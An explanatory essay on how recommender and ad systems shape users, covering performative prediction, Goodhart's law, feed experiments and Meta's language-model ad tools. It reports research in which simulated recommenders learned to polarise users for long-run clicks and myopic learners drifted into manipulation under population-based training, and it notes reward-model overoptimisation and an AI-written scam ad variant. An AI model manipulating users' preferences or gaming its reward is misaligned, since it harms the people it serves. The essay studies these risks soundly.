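A news site can illustrate the difference between a stable model and the one with the lowest risk. The mathematics comes from a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues. When the site treats all readers alike, the half who are keen on politics click 60% of political stories, and the other half click 40%. The site then starts to give political stories more prominence for readers it expects to click, and less for the others. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the click rate rises or falls by 3 points.

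| Model | Prediction for keen readers | Their actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the site changed its layout | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable after retraining | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Lowest performative risk | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The figures for the other readers are the mirror image, so the stable model predicts 35.7% for them and is also exactly right. The last model has a lower loss, even though its predictions are wrong by 7.5 percentage points. By exaggerating the difference between the two groups, it makes keen readers click more and the others click less. People who nearly always or nearly never click are easier to predict, and here this lowers the loss more than the error raises it. Retraining never reaches this model, because each round treats the readers' current behaviour as fixed.

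Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is well behaved and changes to the model don't shift the data too much. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest performative risk. The gap between the two models grows as predictions influence the data more, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

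Accuracy is also poor evidence that a system hasn't changed the people it makes predictions about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from them (no efficient test could tell the two apart). An engineer who checked the stable news model would find it perfectly calibrated and see no trace of the readers' earlier habits.

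According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field tries to find algorithms whose models have low loss on the data those models induce. That can be a strange goal when the data describe people. An algorithm that fully achieved it would replace the news site's stable model with the one that drives the two groups of readers further apart. None of the losses in the table depends on whether readers are glad they clicked, so neither stability nor low performative risk shows that the results are good for them.

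### Whether click systems learn to change people

In Rohin Shah's summary, Russell argues that systems which maximise clicks change people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it is easier to find items that predictable people will click. In politics, the argument goes, this pushes people towards more extreme views. In 2020 Quanta Magazine similarly claimed that YouTube's algorithm amplified people's impulses and so made them easier to satisfy.

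The argument combines predicting clicks with getting more of them, and these aims can diverge. A forecast that gives a person's true click rate has an average log loss of 0.69 if they click half the time, 0.20 if they click 95% of the time and zero if they never click. A system trained only to predict therefore scores at least as well on people who ignore every ad as on people who click every ad. Only a system rewarded for clicks does better when people reliably click than when they reliably ignore ads. In an ad system, the incentive to get clicks comes from the auction.

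The main reply to Russell is that training rewards only immediate results. Suppose today's story makes a reader more partisan, so that her clicks next month are easier to predict. That benefit doesn't affect today's update to the model, because the loss scores only today's click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) states the general principle that a myopic learner, which scores each decision only by its immediate result, has no incentive to change its users, because the change can only improve later results. Accordingly, retraining on the news site stops at 64.3%, although a more manipulative model has a lower loss.

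The reply is correct about incentives, but it doesn't show that myopic systems leave people unchanged. On the news site, the click rates moved from 60% and 40% to 64.3% and 35.7%, even though the system wasn't rewarded for moving them. A similar side effect could occur when a system keeps showing scam ads to people who have clicked them before.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between removing an incentive to change people's preferences and adding an incentive to preserve them. They think removing the incentive is often better, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

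### Training for the long run

The reply no longer holds when a company trains a system on long-run engagement. In reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, it maximises the expected value of

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor, $\gamma$, determines how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ the system is myopic. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a click next week counts almost as much as one today.

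Suppose a recommender will show ten stories to a reader who clicks 30% of the stories from her own political side. If it shows only those, it can expect three clicks. It could instead start with three stories from the other side. She clicks only 10% of these, but they annoy her so much that she then clicks 45% of the stories from her own side. The expected total is then 3.45 clicks, with 0.3 from the first three stories and 3.15 from the other seven. A myopic system would never choose this plan, because the first story is less likely to get a click (10% rather than 30%), but a system with a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.89 would.

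Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe this route to reward with a causal diagram. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks later, and those clicks bring reward. They call the result "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make a different recommendation had recommendations been unable to affect what people prefer. Researchers can test for "manipulation" in this sense, at least in a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two Facebook papers, from 2018 and 2020, as evidence that large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning.

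A drawback of myopic training is that it ignores effects like the ads blindness that led Google to show fewer ads on mobile devices. But rewarding a system for later clicks can lead it either to protect people's attention or to provoke them, depending on which brings more clicks.

### Tests on simulated users

Krueger and colleagues checked whether systems meant to be myopic really are. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions called "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point on the next step. A learner that maximizes only the current step's reward should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms almost always did.

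The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several copies of a learner at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly varies their settings. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores at selection, so they spread. In a separate experiment without selection, a common algorithm called Q-learning, also with a discount factor of zero, kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its occasional random actions weren't enough to separate the effect of the current choice from that of the previous one.

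The researchers then built a simulated news service. Showing a type of user an article increased that type's interest in the topic, and types of user who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender was judged only on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate, but also made the users change faster and their interests change more. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the problem may not show up in weak models.

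All the users were simulated, and the researchers built the service so that any recommender would change them. The experiment shows only that a different training method can increase this change, even when the measure of success stays the same. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service. Krueger and colleagues add that the same problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, because a system can get more approval by changing what people approve of.

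A company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement makes a similar selection by hand. Even if every version is myopic, the selection favours whichever one happened to make people easier to engage. This effect is probably much weaker than in the simulation, because a company compares only a few versions at a time and its engineers can look at why one won.

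Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a system that explicitly aims to maximise long-term reward. It recommended 30 stories to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing story and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing a story from the opposing side made users more likely to click stories from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies of real people, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

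The system learned a strategy with three stages. In about the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. It then showed mostly stories from the opposing side, although few users clicked them, and in the second half it showed stories from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training, but not on centrists, because the rule gave it no way to polarise them.

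A much simpler system earned a similar reward by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one was about as good. But the similar reward also means a company could give up this kind of manipulation without losing many clicks. The simulation can't show how much real platforms would gain, because the size of the advantage depends on the polarisation rule, which the researchers deliberately kept simple.

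One possible remedy is to reward a system for the engagement its recommendations would get if the user's preferences hadn't changed. But people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If someone who used to read recipes becomes interested in politics after a local election, a system that relies on her old preferences will keep showing her recipes.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty for changing users' preferences. They scored recommenders on simulated users by three sets of preferences: those the users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The last set allows for some change that the recommender didn't steer.

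| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| After the recommender's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored very well under the preferences it had helped to create but very badly under the users' original ones. With the penalty, the score that an ordinary engagement metric would reward fell by 30%. These results come from recommenders trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change. When the recommenders trained on an estimated model of the users, the penalty still raised the score under users' original preferences from −1.24 to 5.61, and it reduced engagement by less.

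Some of the improvement is to be expected, because penalizing changes in preferences should improve scores that are based on unchanged preferences. It is harder to estimate how real people's preferences would have developed without the recommender. A company could also object to losing 30% of its engagement, or 14% in the version with an estimated model.

### Evidence from real users

A change in what people see doesn't necessarily mean a change in what they want. The Quanta article describes a researcher who watched Donald Trump's campaign rallies on YouTube and then got recommendations for white supremacist and Holocaust-denial videos. Those recommendations are disturbing, but they don't show that the system changed her views or anyone else's.

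Better evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform. The platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote social good. This made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. According to the paper, the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed what it showed them afterwards.

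Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the campaign increased engagement. The explanation is less certain because it rests on indirect signs, including which categories of content gained space in people's feeds, how conversion rates changed and how the effects varied between users. These signs point more to a change in the recommender than to a change in people's tastes. The paper even suggests that platforms could use such campaigns as a form of exploration, to discover preferences people already have. It therefore supports the worry that a brief change in behaviour can have lasting effects through retraining, but it provides little evidence that recommenders change what people want.

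Google's work on ads blindness is stronger evidence of a change in people, because its two-stage design separates the effect of users' learning from the effect of differences in the ads. But the change was in people's attention and went against the platform's interest, so the work doesn't show that a system learned to change people for its own benefit.

The same design could test Russell's claim. For two months, one random group would use a recommender that optimizes for long-run engagement and another would use a myopic one. Both groups would then see the same fixed selection of stories, and researchers would compare their clicks and ask about their views. If the recommenders kept adapting during this second stage, the groups would see different stories, and researchers could not tell whether the people had changed or only their feeds.

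## Why pressing harder on an incomplete target can make things worse

A ranking system can produce worse results as it gets better at finding high scores, even if it never changes what people want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a feed, the pressure comes from selection. A system that shows the top-scoring post out of 500 puts far more pressure on the score than one that picks a random post from the higher-scoring half.

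A score can fail under harder optimization because it contains errors or because it leaves something out. More accurate measurement helps only with the errors.

### When the score contains errors

Suppose every post has a true value to the reader, and its score is that value plus an independent error. If the values and the errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of zero and the same spread, a post with a score of $u$ has an expected true value of

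$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

A post that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average, because high scores come partly from luck. The click rates of winning ads are overestimated for the same reason. But posts with higher scores are still better on average, so the system should pick the top one. Halving every score would remove the exaggeration without changing the order.

This works only if very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The last column of this table uses a standard heavy-tailed distribution for the errors (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and leaves the true values unchanged.

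| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |

With normal errors, fewer than one post in a trillion would score above 10. With the heavy-tailed errors about one in 900 does, nearly always because of an enormous error. The top post out of 500 would typically score about 9 and be worth less than half as much as a post that scores 4. (The heavy-tailed errors are also more spread out, but normal errors with the same spread would give $u/4$, which still rises with the score.)

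*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring items changes as selection gets stricter. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With errors whose tail is thick enough compared with that of the true values, it becomes negative, so stricter selection does harm. As a rough limit for thick-tailed errors, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation. By this rule, a system should select at least the top half or so when the correlation is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. To pick one post out of 500 safely, a feed would need a correlation of 0.999998, which no measure of human value comes near.

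The rule describes an unfavourable case, and whether it applies depends on the tails of the error and true-value distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, ever stricter selection brings the expected true value back to that of an item picked at random. When independent errors are light-tailed, the expected true value grows without limit if true value has no upper bound. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation also stays useful when true value has a heavier tail than the errors, as it might if a few posts were extraordinarily good.

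Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded score prevents this failure. A predicted click rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a click model can overrate an ad. A count of comments has no such limit. The bound gives less protection when an ad's true value is far below zero, as with an investment scam. The errors also aren't independent of true value in that case, because the promise of 10% a week both attracts clicks and makes the ad harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst items have the thickest-tailed errors, harder selection can do unlimited harm.

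### When the score leaves something out

Suppose someone spends ten minutes on a feed, $a$ minutes on posts that attract clicks and $b$ minutes on posts she values but rarely clicks, such as news from an old friend. Each kind has diminishing returns:

$$\text{true value} = \ln a + \ln b, \qquad a+b=10, \qquad \text{proxy} = \ln a$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
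| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The proxy measures $a$ perfectly, so there is no measurement error to correct. As $a$ rises from 2 to 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, and a company that checked its results then could truthfully report that pursuing clicks had made people better off. As $a$ rises from 9 to 9.99, the proxy gains another 0.10, but the true value falls by 4.50.

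*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this claim. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, such as attention or screen space. The designers can include only some of the attributes in the proxy, and a machine then increases the proxy's value for as long as it can.

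If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If any of it were left, the machine could trade a little more of it for a higher proxy. Under two further conditions, the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designers put in the proxy. Any large enough change to the world has to be either impossible or bad on balance, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. And at least one omitted attribute has to be able to fall far enough. (The two-good example fits the model if the attributes are the logarithms of $a$ and $b$.)

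"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality is highest when each is about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. The loss stops at 29% because negative values have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would also count toward the limit of 100. The loss could grow without limit only if one of the omitted goals could keep getting worse.

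### When more optimisation is safe

The theorem doesn't apply to omitted goods that draw on a different resource. If $b$ stayed at 5 regardless of $a$, raising $a$ from 5 to 10 would raise the true value from 3.22 to 3.91. Much of photo search is like this for the album's owner, who loses nothing when the software gets better at telling her friends apart. But a stranger in the background who would rather stay unidentified does lose something, so whether goods compete can depend on whose interests count.

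Weak optimisation can also be harmless or helpful. In the two-good example, a system that starts at $a=2$ leaves people better off if it stops anywhere before $a=8$. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same pattern in systems trained by reward, where pursuing the proxy improves behaviour up to a threshold and then makes it worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal version called "Goldilocks' law", in which a sufficiently constrained system can use a flawed proxy to improve on the present state. In the same model, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want.

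These results prove that a threshold exists, but they don't show where it is. Someone who watches only the proxy can't tell whether $a$ has passed 5, because the proxy rises with $a$ both below and above 5.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the target, but companies change theirs fairly often.

### How YouTube and Facebook replaced their targets

In 2012 YouTube switched from favouring the videos that got the most clicks to favouring those that people watched for longest. A misleading thumbnail adds little watch time if viewers leave after five seconds. But Edwin Chen, who worked at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, writes in *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* that watch time at YouTube led to videos that were long for the sake of being long, and to clicks on racy thumbnails. He recalls that optimising for engagement at Facebook made Hooters the top result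 for restaurants in Houston, and that optimising for favourites and replies at Twitter put toxic posts at the top of the feed. Chen now runs a company that sells human-labelled data, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion that platforms need better labels, but his examples are specific and fit the theory.

From around 2015, YouTube added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility", though Partnership on AI notes that YouTube hasn't explained what they contain. When YouTube penalised clickbait, engagement fell at first but recovered within months as people found videos they liked better. Google's long-term ad metric reflects a similar finding, that an apparent trade-off in a short test can disappear later.

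Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions" was based on research that linked active use of social media, such as commenting on friends' posts, to well-being, and passive scrolling to envy. According to internal documents described by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, Facebook's point system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment or message. A photo with 200 likes would get 200 points, while a post that started a quarrel and drew 20 likes and ten substantial comments would get 320, because the points didn't depend on whether the comments were friendly.

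Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists some of the main predictions used to build the feed of posts from friends, pages and groups. The system scores about 500 posts for each user. Its models predict whether she will scroll past a post, open it full screen, look at who reacted to it, or follow a link, and how long she will spend on the linked page. One model predicts whether she would press "Show more", which is closer to telling Meta what she wants. Nearly everything else on the list is behaviour that Meta can log without asking her.

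### Comparing engagement with what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement and user satisfaction diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each user's personalised feed. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from.

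The table gives the difference between the personalised feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary between tweets).

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
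| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, the personalised feed matched people's stated wishes slightly better than reverse chronological order did, so engagement ranking does reflect what people want to some extent. It did worse on political tweets, where anger increased most. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the personalised feed, so for political content, at least, the feed that people spent more time on matched their stated wishes less well.

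Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each reader's roughly 20 tweets by how much the reader wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase.

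The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis of a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might therefore find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study is strong evidence about what the algorithm selected in early 2023, but it measured reactions to single tweets and can't show whether those reactions last.

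### What happened when researchers changed the feed

It is harder to establish whether feeds have lasting effects. In experiments around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest a reason to be careful with such results. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald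 Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. For people who already used the algorithm, switching it off changed none of the political attitudes measured.

The second group was about three times as large as the first, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. The researchers found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these activists after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss the effects it had when people first used it. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. The experiment covered only one platform in one summer, and the conservative shift depends on what X's algorithm promoted at the time.

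Other researchers changed the ranking instead of replacing it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a language model scored posts on X for eight attitudes, including partisan hostility and support for political violence, and a browser extension raised or lowered people's exposure to posts expressing them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that in this study, more exposure increased affective polarisation and less exposure reduced it. The change was about 2 points on a 100-point scale after ten days.

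*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties.

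| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gap in feelings between own party and the other | 1.5 points smaller out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Time on X | 19 seconds a day more |
| Reported experience of the platforms | slightly worse |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence | no significant effect |

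In the United States, the gap in feelings has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point reduction undoes roughly two and a half years of growth. The effect is still small, and its statistical support is modest. It passed the usual 5% test, but the study had ten planned main outcomes. If nothing had worked, testing ten outcomes at that level would produce an average of one false positive for every two such studies. The similar result from the ten-day experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. Changing a whole platform could also have a larger effect, because the extension didn't work on phones and gave people who post no reason to change what they wrote.

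If X's feed had already maximized time spent, any change would have reduced it. Four of the five alternatives appeared to increase it, so X had room to reduce hostility and increase engagement at the same time. On Facebook, the two goals do seem to compete, as the theorem assumes, though the platform lost only seconds of use a day. People's experience got worse mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, so a feed that reduces hostility can also be less enjoyable.

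### Comparing the repairs

A company can add the missing good to the score, set a minimum for it, ask people what they value, or keep revising the target. The two-good example shows what each fix achieves when it works as intended. Without any fix, the true value in the example falls without limit.

| Repair | Information it needs | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Add $b$ to the score at a fifth of its proper weight | a measure of $b$ and a rough exchange rate | 2.63 |
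| Require $b$ to be at least 3 | a measure of $b$ and a minimum | 3.04 |
| Use survey answers as labels | honest answers from a representative sample | 3.22, if people know what they value |
| Review the target after every minute that shifts | which good people would now gain more from | at least 3.18 once it reaches the middle |

Adding a term to the objective works quite well even when its weight is badly wrong, as long as somebody can measure the good that the objective left out. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into such a term, and a photo service can similarly add penalties for insulting labels. The weak point is the measure, because people can learn to score well on it without providing the good it stands for. Facebook gave comments a high weight as a sign of friendly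 conversation, but people could also get comments by starting quarrels. If a language model scores posts for hostility, a politician who wants a larger audience can learn to express contempt in words that the model rates as polite.

A minimum requires no exchange rate, but nothing rewards the system for exceeding it. In the example it stops at $b=3$, although 5 would be better. People can also satisfy a limit by choosing what to count, as with Meta's Variance Reduction System, which counts showings instead of people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the strictest version, in which the machine must leave everything outside the proxy unchanged. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the machine would need a list of what to leave unchanged, which is the same list the designers couldn't write. And when all ten minutes are in use, the rule blocks every change, including the helpful move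 from $a=2$ to $a=5$.

Surveys measure the missing value more directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a model trained on answers to survey questions shown in its short-video feed. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) gives the question as "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers. According to Social Media Today, Meta says the match between recommendations and people's true interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. If a company trains a model on survey answers and then judges it by similar answers, the survey has become the new target, so an independent measure would be more convincing.

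Most people never answer survey questions, so a platform has to use a model to predict their answers. The company also chooses the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) validated a survey measure by how well it predicts whether people return the next day. Ranking partly by this measure improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test. These results make the measure attractive to a platform, but choosing a question because it predicts return visits may bring the old target back in another form. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found some survey models correlated with long-term retention and others did not, depending on the wording, but that no clear public evidence was known.

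Honest survey answers can also be incomplete. Someone who believes in a fake investment scheme might say that its ad matches her interests perfectly. The people a hostile post attacks may not be among the readers the platform surveys. This is one reason to combine surveys with a separate term for hostility, as in the tie-breaking test on Twitter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers who can revise the target need only know which attributes matter most at the moment, target those, and check again before the world has changed much. This assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources and reduces other attributes only when doing so raises the proxy. In the example, a reviewer who switches targets each time a minute shifts stays close to the best split, but one who first checks when $a$ is 9.99 finds the true value already at −2.30.

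The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the target, early enough to act on it. A company can defeat the review by measuring only what it hopes to improve, or by revising the target when revenue falls but waiting when harm rises. It can also misread its corrections if it reviews only their immediate results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* found that a moderation campaign still affected engagement after it ended, and recommends judging such changes by their long-term effects on the whole system.

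## Models that understand more but are trained on the same signals

When a company reviews an incomplete target, a language model could supply some of the evidence the target leaves out. It can often spot a promise of impossible returns in the text of an ad, and it may recognize from the comments under a photo that the person pictured has died. The click models and image classifiers of 2015 could do neither. But companies are putting language models into the same ad systems and mostly training them on the same clicks and purchases.

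### Meta's Generative Recommender

In March 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that language models were "not a big part of the work" in the company's core ranking, according to Digiday's *'Not a big part of the work'*. By July this had begun to change. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li announced the Meta Generative Recommender, which she called "a paradigm shift". She said Meta now uses language models to reason about ads and people's preferences together and predict the best ad for each person, instead of scoring every possible ad individually.

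AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*, which draws on an interview with Meta vice president Matt Steiner, makes the change look more modest. When someone opens Facebook, a retrieval model narrows tens of millions of ads to a shortlist, and a larger ranking model picks from it. Language models now describe each ad's text and images in "semantic tokens", shared units that stand for attributes such as brand, colour and style. A small generative model uses the ads and posts a person has engaged with to predict which ads would be relevant. Its suggestions are added to those of the older retrieval model, which still runs.

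The tokens matter most for new ads. Meta's models used to tie results to ID numbers for each advertiser, campaign and product, so a new ad started with almost no record. Now an ad for new bike pedals can benefit from what the system has learned about similar pedals. A fake investment scheme that returned under a new advertiser's name would presumably benefit too, because its ad would share most of its tokens with the banned one. The system could then find likely clickers sooner. A fraud team could use the same similarity to catch the ad before anyone saw it.

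The gains so far are small. Early pilots raised conversions in apps by 1% on Instagram, and AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports a rise of nearly 2% in targeted segments since the system launched on Facebook feeds. Meta also announced 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in July, but credited those to GEM and to its models of users' histories.

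*Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Jiang, 2026) describes a generative ad system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model writes out an ad's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, and keeps only the most promising partial identifiers at each step. Ranking them by likelihood alone can drop valuable ads too early. Suppose the model gives clothing ads a likelihood of 60% and loan ads 5%, but a clothing ad earns 1 cent and a loan ad earns 20 cents. Ranking by likelihood favors clothing, even though loans have higher expected earnings, at 1.0 cent to 0.6. Kuaishou's new version takes "commercial value" into account at this stage, and revenue rose by 3.07% over the earlier system. The paper calls this "value alignment", but it uses the phrase for what the platform earns rather than for what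 people want, which is its meaning in alignment theory.

Language models now also process every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram, for everything from topic to tone. According to Business Today's *Can't stop doomscrolling on Instagram?*, the system still predicts whether a person will watch a post to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. On the July call, Li described reshares and time spent as strong signs of a better match between posts and people. The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues called that assumption into question for political posts.

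Two newer features give Meta a different kind of evidence. Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets people describe in their own words what they want to see, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed". If someone with an eating disorder watches every diet video to the end, Meta can't learn from her viewing record that she wants no more of them, but it can learn this from a written request. Meta reports over 80% retention among people who engage with the Facebook feature, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that they got the feed they asked for.

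### Ad text trained on click rate

A model that writes ads can come up with a misleading headline itself, whereas a system that only chooses between ads can favour one if an advertiser has written it.

Meta's advertising software includes a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The first version imitated curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, trained to write text that people click.

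They began with old ads for which advertisers had tried several texts while keeping the picture and the targeting the same. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. They then trained a reward model, which gives any text a score $r$, using a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function that turns a weighted sum into a click probability. If text A scores 1 and text B scores 0, the model gives A a 73% chance of having the higher click rate. A model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

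The writing model then produced ad texts, got a score for each, and adjusted its weights to maximise the average of

$$r - \beta \times (\text{difference from a reference model}) - \alpha \times (\text{length})$$

The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from ordinary ad writing. Jiang and colleagues added the third because the model tended to write overly long texts. This is a small example of a system overdoing something its score rewards, and it was easy to fix because software can count words. No term in the formula measures whether the text is true.

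The field test ran from February to April 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Each advertiser got either AdLlama or the best imitation model, chosen at random. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate and created 18.5% more ad variations. The evidence for the higher click-through rate is decent but not overwhelming (p = 0.03). The test compared AdLlama with another AI model rather than with human writing.

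Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But their analysis focuses on clicks, showings, and the numbers of ads and variations, none of which measure whether an ad made a false claim or disappointed a customer. They acknowledge that they use click rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. If the new texts brought in people who were 6.3% less likely to buy after clicking, the extra clicks would have produced no extra sales.

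Advertisers provide a check that automated ad ranking lacks, because they can edit a suggested text or refuse it. A bookshop owner will probably strike out a claim that her shop has a café when it doesn't. A fraudster won't object to a false promise, and Horwitz's test ad about earning 10% a week got an AI-written variant that made the offer sound more reliable. (Nothing in the reporting shows whether AdLlama wrote it.)

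By July 2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. Meta has also introduced a tool that uses an ad's results to inform decisions about the next one. This check becomes less useful as more of that loop runs without an advertiser reading the text.

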